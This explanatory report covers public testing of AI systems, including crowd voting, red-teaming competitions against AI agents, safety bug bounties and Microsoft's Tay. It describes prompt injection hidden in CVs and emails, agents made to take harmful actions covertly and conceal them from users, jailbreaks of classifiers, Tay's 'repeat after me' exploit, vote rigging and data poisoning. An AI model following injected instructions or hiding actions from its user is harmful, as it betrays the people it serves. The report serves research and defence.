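# Open Public Testing of AI When Some Participants Are Hostile

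## What is open testing of AI, and what counts as sabotage?

In open testing, members of the public use an AI system so that its makers or evaluators can learn from the results. The systems are mostly chatbots and agents built on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to write replies and, for agents, how to carry out tasks such as browsing the web. Organisers open their tests because the public will use a system in ways its makers never thought to try. Open tests also let in people who want the test to fail, who want it to favour one product, or who are not paying much attention. Sabotage here means an attempt to mislead the organisers, prevent them from learning anything, or waste their effort.

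### The four main forms

In one form of open testing, a developer releases a chatbot that learns from the people who talk to it, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3 in 2022. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* that paid annotators are expensive and in limited supply, while the public talks about what it wants to for as long as the system stays online. Users contribute their messages and sometimes preference feedback, which is a judgement of the model's answers such as a thumbs up or down. The risk is data poisoning, in which an attacker puts harmful examples in the data a model learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted less than 24 hours on Twitter in 2016, as the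 first real-world case.

Crowd voting requires much less of each visitor. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and then chooses one, declares a tie, or rejects both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a log of nearly 1.8 million such contests from the site's first sixteen months, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a total of more than 3 million votes by April 2025. The operators use the votes to score each model and publish a ranking.

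Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Developers hire experts for this and automate parts of it. Public red teaming extends the work to people with no training in attacking software. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) expect these testers to find failures that experts would not think to look for, such as a system that breaks down in another language or cultural setting. Many testers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests. Testers of agents also try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, so that it acts against its user or operator. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for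 instructions that a user types in directly.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of real flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI opened one for safety problems, with fairly narrow terms, alongside its existing bounty for conventional security holes (OpenAI, 2026). A prompt injection that hijacks someone's agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time. Jailbreaks fall outside the public programme, although the company runs private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk.

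### The path of one contribution

A contribution passes through recruitment, interaction, submission, judging and use, and it can go wrong at every step. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how a campaign with invited outsiders runs. A public event runs in much the same way, but the organizers have less control over who takes part.

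OpenAI recruits testers whose expertise fits its open questions about a model. For GPT-4 it gave priority to natural science and cybersecurity, and for the image generator DALL-E 3 it put more weight on experience with misinformation and bias. A voting website such as Chatbot Arena does not select its participants. Its operators tell voters apart by network address, so a person with many addresses can pass for many voters. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person acts through many accounts to gain the influence of many people. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* analysed the problem in peer-to-peer networks, which protect themselves from a bad machine by spreading the same job over several machines. This fails if one machine is posing as all of them. A poll has the same weakness, because extra votes add safety only when they come from different people.

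Next, the participant uses a version of the system through an interface. The choice of version matters even when everyone is honest. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testing an early model without safeguards shows what the model can do, but that the findings may be obsolete by release. A saboteur at this stage can use only prompts that reveal nothing, or try to identify the models in a supposedly blind vote.

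Participants then submit their findings. OpenAI usually asks its red teamers for the prompt and reply, the type of problem, a risk rating, and notes on how they chose the rating. Reviewers can examine these details, but a dishonest participant can exaggerate or invent them. When participants vote instead, they submit a single click and give no reasons.

Judging a red-team finding means deciding whether the reply broke a rule. Ahmad and colleagues call this a key challenge, partly because some findings fall under no existing policy. Bounty programmes triage incoming reports, sorting them into real, duplicate, minor and worthless ones, and too many invalid reports can use up the reviewers' time. Votes get far less scrutiny. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that Chatbot Arena's filters mostly aimed to keep out bots and did little to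 separate good human votes from bad ones.

The last step is use, where a single contribution can affect many tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its red teamers as seeds, had GPT-4 write many similar ones, and built automated tests from the enlarged set. This gives a good prompt much more influence, and it would presumably do the same for a misleading prompt that had passed judging.

### Attacks on the model and attacks on the test

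People who run a red-teaming programme want as many attacks on the model as they can get, meaning attempts to make the AI system misbehave. Sabotage is an attack on the test itself, though it can consist of the same words as an attack on the model.

Suppose somebody sends a chatbot an abusive message about an ethnic group, phrased mildly enough to get past a filter, and the chatbot joins in. In a red-teaming exercise, this is a useful finding. The participant submits the exchange, a reviewer sends the message again and gets a similar reply, and the developer has a new case to fix and test against. But if the chatbot learns from its conversations, the message becomes a training example of how people talk, with no label marking it as wrong. Ju and colleagues had this problem with conversations from BlenderBot 3. Users had not labelled their own messages as safe or unsafe, so every message,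 including abuse, counted as safe by default.

Researchers use the term "gaslight troll" for a user who sends only abuse and marks it as safe. In a simulation, they trained a program to sort messages into safe and unsafe, using data from a mixture of users. Its error rate was 4% when all the users were honest and 21% when gaslight trolls supplied half the data. Half is a pessimistic assumption, and the training sets held only 200 messages. In the real BlenderBot 3 sample, paid raters judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all human messages.

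Whether the message in this example is a finding or poison depends on what the organisers do with it after it arrives. In a second example, OpenAI's bounty covers ways of manipulating the signals the company uses to decide whether to trust an account. A researcher who reports such a trick may earn a reward, but somebody who uses it to vote a thousand times is attacking a test.

### Discovery, measurement and training

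Organisers use public input for discovery, measurement and training. Discovery means finding individual flaws. Measurement means estimating a rate or a ranking, such as how often a model gives bad medical advice or which of two models people prefer. Training uses the input to change the model itself. One programme can combine several of these uses. Schwartz and colleagues recommend red teaming to find failures, followed by field tests, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over several sessions, to measure to what extent those failures occur in ordinary use.

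A developer can confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it, without having to judge whether the person who reported it is honest. For example, red teamers working on GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model would sometimes, without being asked, answer in an imitation of the user's own voice, and a developer can test for that directly. Models answer partly at random, so one attempt may not settle the matter. OpenAI deals with this by requiring that a prompt injection work half the time. Reproducing an output shows that it recurs, but someone must still judge whether it is harmful enough to matter. This check also fails if the developer has changed the model since the report.

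A vote or a rating records what one person thought at one moment, and asking again is a different test. Chen and colleagues could show this unusually well because many models on Chatbot Arena never changed. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1% over the whole sample. When they followed the same voter on the same pair, the rise was 2.30 points a month. People had become harder to please, so somebody repeating an old vote to check it might well have got a different answer even if everyone was honest. A second person is no better as a check. Zhao and colleagues gave four motivated computer science students unlimited time to assess answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance,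 the students never scored above about 27, and on some points they scored below zero.

Votes still carry information in aggregate. Over the months of 2024 when Chen and colleagues saw voters grow harsher, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change. But the information exists only in the total, and a saboteur can shift the total. Suppose a share *p* of honest voters prefers model A to model B, and a fraction *f* of all votes comes from people who always pick B. The observed share for A is then (1 − *f*) × *p*. With *p* at 55% and *f* at 10%, A gets 49.5% and loses. Collecting ten times as many votes in the same proportions produces the same wrong winner with a smaller margin of error.

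Worthless reports do less harm when the aim is to find flaws than when it is to measure something. If 90 reports out of 100 are worthless, the flaws in the other ten are still real, and the loss is the time spent on the 90, plus any valid reports a tired reviewer threw out by mistake. Training is closer to measurement. Each thumbs up changes the model a little, mixed in with thousands of others, and there is usually no way to replay one to check whether it was sincere.

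### Who causes the trouble

Troublesome participants want different things. Trolls want to see the system behave badly in public, or simply enjoy spoiling it. Ju and colleagues model several kinds besides the gaslight troll, including users who label everything safe, users who label everything unsafe, and "master trolls" who pair difficult messages with wrong labels. Vote riggers want to move one model up or down a ranking, and the obvious suspect is a developer with a product to sell. Fabricators invent flaws or inflate trivial ones to get the reward. Careless contributors click whatever gets them to the next screen, without trying to influence the test.

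The remaining group finds real flaws but does not report them. A jailbreak that few people know about is useful to anyone who wants to misuse the model, and Ahmad and colleagues list the leaking of such techniques among the risks of red teaming. They also worry that early access gives testers an unfair head start in research or business. These risks are not quite the same as withholding flaws, but both give testers reasons to withhold them. Unreported flaws leave no trace in the data, so organisers who receive few reports cannot tell whether the model is sound or whether testers broke it and did not report it.

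Carelessness and malice are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same responses. A vote for the worse answer may come from someone rigging the vote, someone who did not read either answer, or someone with unusual taste. In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) studied 1,000 people paid 20 cents each to fill in a survey. The survey included two easy questions with known answers as checks, and 432 people failed at least one. Some of those who failed, a little over 6% of all the workers, had otherwise followed the instructions and given valid answers. Of the 568 who passed both checks, only 335 gave answers without fault. More than a fifth of the other 233 were what the researchers call smart deceivers, who kept to the required format but entered filler such as "one, two, three". These proportions may not hold for unpaid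 visitors to a chatbot, but the researchers' caution against inferring intention from a response alone still applies.

The effect of participants' behaviour may matter more to an organiser than their intention. *Spot The Bot* (2020), a paper on evaluating chatbots, mentions that conversations gathered from the public for an earlier contest, ConvAI2, were unusable. Organisers learn nothing from such a test, whether the participants were hostile or bored. Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena and replaced 10% of them with random ones, as indifferent visitors might cast. Two of the three models they followed moved five places in the ranking, one up and one down. When the same share of votes deliberately favoured a chosen model, that model rose at least four places in all three cases.

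Intent still matters, because random errors partly cancel out while deliberate ones skew results in the same direction. In the simulation by Ju and colleagues, users who labelled carelessly raised the classifier's error rate from 4% to 16%, and users who reversed most of their labels raised it to 31%. A hostile participant can also study a check and learn to pass it, which a careless one has no reason to do.

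## What do open crowds find that closed teams miss?

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which anyone can sign up to attack AI models for money. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, it held one with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules, and that more than 60,000 succeeded. These totals alone don't prove that the crowd found anything a hired team would have missed. To judge that, we also need to know who made the successful attacks, how well those attacks work on other systems, and what experts and automated attackers find when they try the same thing.

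### Two competitions against AI agents

Participants attacked 22 language models, several of them still unreleased, in 44 simulated deployments. In one scenario, an agent worked as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the participant had to make it reveal someone else's record. In another, an agent scored job applications, and the participant had to hide text in a CV so that a candidate with too little experience would get at least eight out of ten. Each model had a code name, so participants did not know whose product they were attacking. Prizes totaling $171,800 rewarded the number of breaks, speed, and being the first to break a given model in a given scenario.

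Automatic judges decided which breaks counted. In some scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as changing another user's record. In others, three language models read the exchange and decided by majority vote. Some scenarios used both methods. Participants could appeal a limited number of rejections a day, first to a stronger model and then to staff at the UK institute. Nobody had a reason to appeal an acceptance, so appeals corrected only wrongful rejections. When Zou and colleagues read some of the accepted breaks, they found a few that technically met the rules but not their intent. For example, one participant, who had to make an agent speak French against its instructions, asked it to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. The total number of accepted breaks is therefore probably somewhat too high.

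Even so, every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. Instructions hidden in material that the agent read worked almost five times as often as instructions typed into the chat. After the competition, Zou and colleagues kept 4,700 of the attacks as a test set and ran them on 19 models. A single attempt per scenario produced a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts brought most models close to 100%. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

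A small number of people found a large share of the breaks. Gray Swan's (2025) summary of the results lists 161 prize winners. The top five tied at 924 different breaks each and were ranked by speed. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably beaten all but one of the models in all 44 scenarios and run out of things to break. The next five had between 835 and 910. These ten people, about half a percent of the participants, made 8,955 breaks, about 14% of the total.

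A later competition, held in late 2025, was smaller and harder. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, together with researchers from several AI companies, the UK institute and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 and made 271,588 attempts on 13 models; 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Participants could use only indirect prompt injection, and in most scenarios they had to make the agent take a harmful action and give no sign of it in its final message to the user. In one scenario, an agent checking somebody's email marks a message about an important deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user would see nothing wrong, so a developer who relies on complaints will not hear about this kind of failure.

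Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini in all 37. They found breaks at a roughly constant rate until the end, which suggests that they were still some way from finding them all.

Activity was even more concentrated among a few participants than in the first competition. The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues grouped the successful attacks by wording and found five families that worked almost unchanged in several scenarios and on several models. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five families, including the largest, each came entirely from one person.

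Most of these results came from a few very good attackers whom the organisers could not have named in advance. That is a different argument for openness from the usual one, which is that a crowd brings variety. The organisers lose little if several hundred others do nothing useful, but much more if one of the good attackers stays away or keeps a broad weakness secret. If the person behind the largest family had done either, the competition might well have missed the most general flaw it uncovered.

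A shared competition can also show whether attacks that break one company's model work on others, which a company testing only its own model cannot learn. Dziemian and colleagues tried a selection of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others, while none of those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 model worked on Opus. Attacks on the strongest model were therefore the most useful to the other companies. The organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave the complete set to the two government institutes.

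CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives a further reason to hold such events, which is that a fixed list of test prompts doesn't adapt to defences as real attackers do. This is also a reason to repeat them, as Gray Swan has done. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model developed by Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty on agents running in the same software as commercial products.

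### Anthropic's bounty and public demo

Anthropic has tested one kind of defence, Constitutional Classifiers, on both a selected group and the general public. A Constitutional Classifier is a second model that reads a chatbot's inputs and outputs and blocks exchanges on subjects that a written list of rules forbids. Anthropic built it mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on nearly all questions, from helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company reasons that a novice would need many detailed and correct answers in a row, so a trick that works on only one question is much less dangerous.

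Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first test, a bug bounty, in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, choosing them for available time, experience and signs of ethical judgement. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants tried to get the chatbot to answer ten forbidden questions, and a report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many it got answered. A language model compared each answer with what the chatbot would have said without safeguards, and an answer counted if it had at least half as much detail.

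Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained more than five answers, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. The researchers used usage logs and a survey to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic cites more than 3,000 hours.

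This was a good result for the defence, with two large qualifications. The prototype would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for it to be deployed. Many of the best reports also succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by getting past the classifier. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others made the model write so much that the answer scored points by accident.

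One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the surrounding software had kept sending up to 128 tokens, or fragments of words, after the classifier flagged an answer as harmful. The developers had set out to test the classifier, and an outsider found a flaw in the system that was supposed to act on its results. This is the clearest example in the bounty of a problem that the system's builders had overlooked.

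Anthropic then opened a demo to anyone from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article with the same title as the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. It also shows 339 users passing the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out visitors who didn't pass it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline, partly because that participant had fed the model pieces of the last answer.

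| | Bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 405 invited from 800 applicants | Open to anyone |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in one week |
| Classifier | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Later version, after work to reduce refusals |
| Questions | Ten, on four types of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
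| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automatic grader throughout |
| Top prize | $15,000 | None at first, $20,000 from the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Too much else changed between the two rounds to conclude that opening the test to the public made the difference. The demo's classifier let more harmless chemistry through, which also left more room for disguised questions. The demo had fewer questions, all on one subject, and an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real criminal could learn that only by trying to follow the instructions. The prize was also higher, and the winners succeeded after Anthropic had announced it.

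The difference between one universal jailbreak and none could also be due to chance. Suppose both groups had faced the same system and the true rate of discovery was the demo's, one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If discoveries come at random, a group working for 4,720 hours would find none a little more than a quarter of the time.

Later rounds make openness an even less likely explanation. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers that guarded a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounty results for four successive systems. The oldest has the same basic design as the classifiers of early 2025, with one model checking questions and another checking answers. Red teamers made 695,000 queries against it and found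 13 serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. So a paid bounty could find universal jailbreaks once the system was practical enough to deploy.

Cunningham and colleagues then had a single classifier read the question and answer together, which makes it harder to disguise an answer with a code agreed in the question. Red teamers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, one of them universal. They found five in 569,000 queries to a two-stage version that used less compute. In the final version, which refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, they found one in 198,000 queries, after roughly 1,700 hours of attacks. The rate fell from 0.019 serious weaknesses per thousand queries in the oldest system to 0.005 in the final one. But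 at the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce between three and four on average, and one or none by chance about one time in nine. The trend is encouraging, though comparing only the first and last systems would give weak evidence for it.

### Language and culture

The argument for varied testers is stronger when testing requires knowledge that the developer's staff lack. Someone skilled at attacking software still cannot tell whether a chatbot's reply contains an insult if they do not speak the language. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises that recruited widely for such reasons.

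The first exercise was part of a pilot for ARIA, a NIST programme for assessing the risks and effects of AI. In September and October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence let any adult living in the United States enrol, and 457 people did. They tested three language models online in three everyday settings, trying to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser produce false facts or nonsensical itineraries, and a guide to film and television reveal spoilers. The organisers then chose a team from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise at a security conference that October. There they attacked office software from four developers and assessed whether NIST's own list of AI risks was useful as a guide to testing.

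In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a challenge covering nine countries and nine languages in Asia and the Pacific. Participants, in person and online, looked for bias specific to a language or culture. Kennedy and colleagues write that the results helped build new test sets and showed the Singapore government where to look next. They also hope other countries can copy the method, since a list of harms drawn up in one place may miss what people elsewhere find offensive.

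One would most expect an open crowd to catch this sort of failure. But Kennedy and colleagues mainly describe how the exercises worked. They don't report how many failures the ARIA pilot or the Singapore challenge found, and they give no example of a harmful reply that a team from one country had tested for and missed. The case for recruiting across languages therefore rests more on a sensible argument than on measured results.

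In the 2025–26 analysis of the Gray Swan data, attacks that switched languages or used non-English text succeeded 1.9% of the time, against 4.3% for the most successful technique. These participants used a foreign language to disguise an instruction, so the result doesn't show whether a model gives worse or more prejudiced answers to people who ordinarily speak that language. A prize for hijacking agents gives participants no reason to test for that.

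### Breaks per attempt

A count of breaks is good evidence that a model can fail, but poor evidence of how often it fails in use. The failure rate depends on the denominator, even for the same month of attacks. Dividing all the breaks in the first Gray Swan competition by all the attempts gives about 3.4%. Zou and colleagues define their success rate by user sessions, and their rates for each type of attack average 12.7%. Neither figure is the chance that an agent will fail with an ordinary customer, because ordinary customers are not trying to make it fail.

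Participants in the study by Dziemian and colleagues could see the conversation into which they were inserting an attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off any extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for a single attack on an agent without such filters. But an agent that reads thousands of messages a day gives an attacker many chances, so even a success rate of half a percent could be serious.

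Many successful attacks are also unreliable. The organisers had too many attempts to run each one twice, and when they later repeated some of the successful ones on the same models, some failed. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, which is the rate OpenAI requires for prompt injections in its bounty. The totals for each model will therefore include some attacks that worked once by luck.

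Ranking models by these totals makes sabotage a problem again. The later competition calculated a model's success rate by dividing successful attacks by all chats with that model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about 19,600 chats and a rate of 8.5%. Another 19,600 harmless chats would have halved that rate without fixing any of the model's flaws. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but a saboteur could have varied the wording. The models' code names would have made it harder to favour a chosen company. Nothing suggests that anybody tried this. Anthropic had a milder version of the problem when some people seemed to be using their free bounty access for other work. Cunningham and colleagues excluded participants whose queries the classifiers had blocked 5% of the time or less, because including those queries would have made the defence look stronger than it was.

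Self-selection also limits the results, because volunteers choose work that interests or pays them. Anthropic's bounty paid participants once an answer reached half the full detail, so they had little reason to go further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a better incentive might have produced stronger attacks. The ARIA organisers kept enrolment open but specifically invited applications from security specialists, lawyers and AI researchers. If such a crowd finds no flaws in some area, it may only be because nobody chose to look there.

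### Public exercises as theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues raised a broader objection when governments were starting to write red teaming into policy. They examined six earlier exercises, including the public event at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. The organisers of crowd exercises gave people limited time and access only through an interface, and participants mostly looked for risks that were easy to find. Harder risks might have gone completely untested. The organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour they found in only half of the six cases. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people without making them much safer.

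Newer competitions partly address this. Gray Swan set the scenarios and the criteria for success in advance, gave participants weeks, and paid extra for the first break of each model in each scenario, which encouraged them to go beyond the easiest targets. The top participants had identical scores, which suggests that at least they covered nearly all the targets. Developers also received the attacks to use in testing their next models.

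The companies under test still have considerable influence. They helped pay for both Gray Swan competitions, and the published results of the first identify seven of the 22 models only by code name, at their developers' request. Some of the seven did worse than most of the named models. Developers can learn just as much from a result when it is anonymous, but it is less useful to customers choosing between products. In Anthropic's demo, Anthropic had built the defence and also decided which of the four successful attacks counted as universal. It published its reasons and paid all four winners.

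### Experts and automated attackers

None of these exercises gave invited experts, an open crowd and an automated attacker the same system, questions and number of hours, as a fair comparison would require. It is also hard to say which of them tested a crowd. Zou and colleagues call the participants in a public competition "expert red teamers", which was plainly true of the top scorers. In practice, an open competition is partly a way to find experts whom nobody has hired yet. Gray Swan offered the top ten participants fast-tracked job interviews with itself and the UK institute, and the ARIA organisers drew a small team from their best scorers.

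There is one clear case of public testers finding something that automated tests had missed. Before the demo, Sharma and colleagues tried thousands of machine-made jailbreaks on their improved classifiers, including types held out of the training data. The system blocked more than 95% of them, and no single technique got all ten test questions answered. They took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. A two-person team found a universal jailbreak within a week of the demo's opening. The demo may not have used exactly the same configuration, and its grader helped participants. Still, the automated test tried combinations of known tricks, whereas participants could see what the classifier blocked and change their approach. Dziemian and colleagues describe the same pattern in other defences, which stopped every attack in a fixed test but failed against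 attackers who adapted to them.

Automated attackers can also adapt, and they work especially well when experts run them. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's two-stage system in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. They do not say how many hours this took, so the experts may just have worked longer. But a company relying on the bounty alone would have believed the system had no such weakness. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that no red teamer has yet found a universal jailbreak in the final version, but bounty participants had found none in the previous version either.

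## What happened to Tay and other chatbots opened to the public?

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down within a day because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. There is little public evidence that Tay learned much from hostile users, although the usual account is that they taught it to talk that way, and they certainly tried. The distinction matters to anyone planning an open test, because guarding against users who corrupt a model requires different precautions from guarding against users who find an embarrassing bug in it.

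### Tay's day online

Tay imitated a 19-year-old American girl and also chatted on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft executive Peter Lee describes it in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) as entertainment for 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) adds that engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and expected it to learn more patterns of speech from the people it talked to.

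Lee writes that Microsoft had built "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. The stated purpose of the stress tests was to make talking to Tay a positive experience, which is different from hiring people to try to break it. Microsoft did expect some trouble. Company sources in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* said Tay had some filters for vulgarity, and the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) points to a special rule for questions about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry.

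The same blog has the most precise timeline, pieced together from posts on Twitter and on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. The first /pol/ thread about Tay appeared at 11:00 on the Wednesday. For almost six hours people taunted the bot more or less at random, but the blogger thinks this didn't corrupt it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions for doing this on /pol/. The blog gives no time zone, so these times are hard to compare with those of the launch and the shutdown.

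Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute, according to IEEE Spectrum. A Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database reports that Microsoft then took Tay offline, after a last tweet about needing sleep, and spent hours deleting the worst messages. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) reports that the company accidentally switched Tay back on almost a week later. Tay's replacement, Zo, steered away from politics and religion and left the conversation if a user insisted on discussing them.

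### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

BuzzFeed News reported that one user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then gave the command "repeat after me", and Tay repeated the remark. Many of the worst examples follow this pattern. Tay also had a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and posted a message over it, and someone sent it a picture of Hitler. Neither trick requires any change to the model.

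Tay also wrote offensive replies that users had not dictated. An article from The Verge, also in the AI Incident Database, describes two replies about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, neither of which a user had dictated. One called her a hero and the other denied that she was a real woman. IEEE Spectrum treats another reply as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism".

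Remarks that nobody dictated to Tay could also have come from the data Microsoft used before launch, and Smerity argues in *TayAndYou* that they did. One apparently witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and Smerity expected most of the replies that drew attention to be near copies of old tweets. On this view, Tay was toxic before the public spoke to it and may not have learned from its conversations at all. The blog Exploring Possibility Space first claimed that dictated text entered Tay's vocabulary and resurfaced later, but the blogger withdrew this after searching for an example and finding none. The blogger thought the Gervais reply was an ordinary mistake by a program that joins associated words without understanding them.

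Microsoft's statements leave it unclear whether Tay learned its inappropriate responses from users. Before the launch, Microsoft researcher Kati London told BuzzFeed News that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it. On 24 March the company said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016). But a day later Lee wrote that attackers had "exploited a vulnerability". Microsoft never published how Tay learned, how quickly it did so, or which vulnerability the attackers had exploited.

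Tay became a standard example of data poisoning anyway. In 2020 Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and others released a catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems, announced in Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). The catalogue's *Case Studies Page* says that coordinated users poisoned Tay's training data, citing Lee's post and the IEEE Spectrum article. Lee's post says only that AI systems "feed off" good and bad interactions, and the article's evidence is the Gervais reply. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay for the catalogue, so the entry may rest on inside knowledge. Still, the public evidence is thin for Vassilev and colleagues' claim that Tay was the first real-world case of data poisoning.

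The right repair depended on why Tay posted offensive messages. If it only repeated what people dictated, Microsoft could delete the repeat command, and anyone could check the repair by typing the command again. If Tay had learned from the abuse, engineers would have to find the bad examples and retrain the model without them. Someone with the complete logs could probably tell which had happened by comparing Tay's answers to harmless questions in the morning with its answers in the evening.

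### Could Microsoft have seen it coming?

Lee took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack, but described it as "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". Reason (2016) doubted that there was much coordination. The blog's timeline suggests something in between, with hours of scattered taunting followed by one post of instructions that anybody could use. If that is right, the attack needed very little organisation, because one person found the trick by chance and another knew where to post it.

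Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that the abuse was foreseeable even if the particular method was not. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Because its developers cannot know how it will behave after release, they argue, developers should expect surprises and guard against them beforehand. The three had published similar warnings in 2008 and 2011. They also say Microsoft should have had people monitor Tay for at least the first 24 hours, closely enough to stop any offensive tweet before the public saw it. The attackers would then have lost their audience and would not have known whether they had succeeded.

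At 100 tweets a minute, ten people at a time could have read every tweet before Tay posted it, if each person could check ten a minute. Microsoft could have afforded that, or it could have made Tay post more slowly.

The argument about learning software is less secure, because it assumes that Tay failed by learning. If "repeat after me" caused most of the damage, Tay failed as ordinary software does. The blogger at Exploring Possibility Space holds this view, guessing that the command was left over from development and blaming poor quality control, but admits to having no access to the code. A leftover command would have been easier to foresee than corrupted learning, and the blogger later found the same phrase in scripts for ALICE, an older chatbot. Corrupted learning had a precedent too. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes Bot or Not?, a 2014 game whose bot learned from its conversations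 and went wrong after the game became popular on Reddit.

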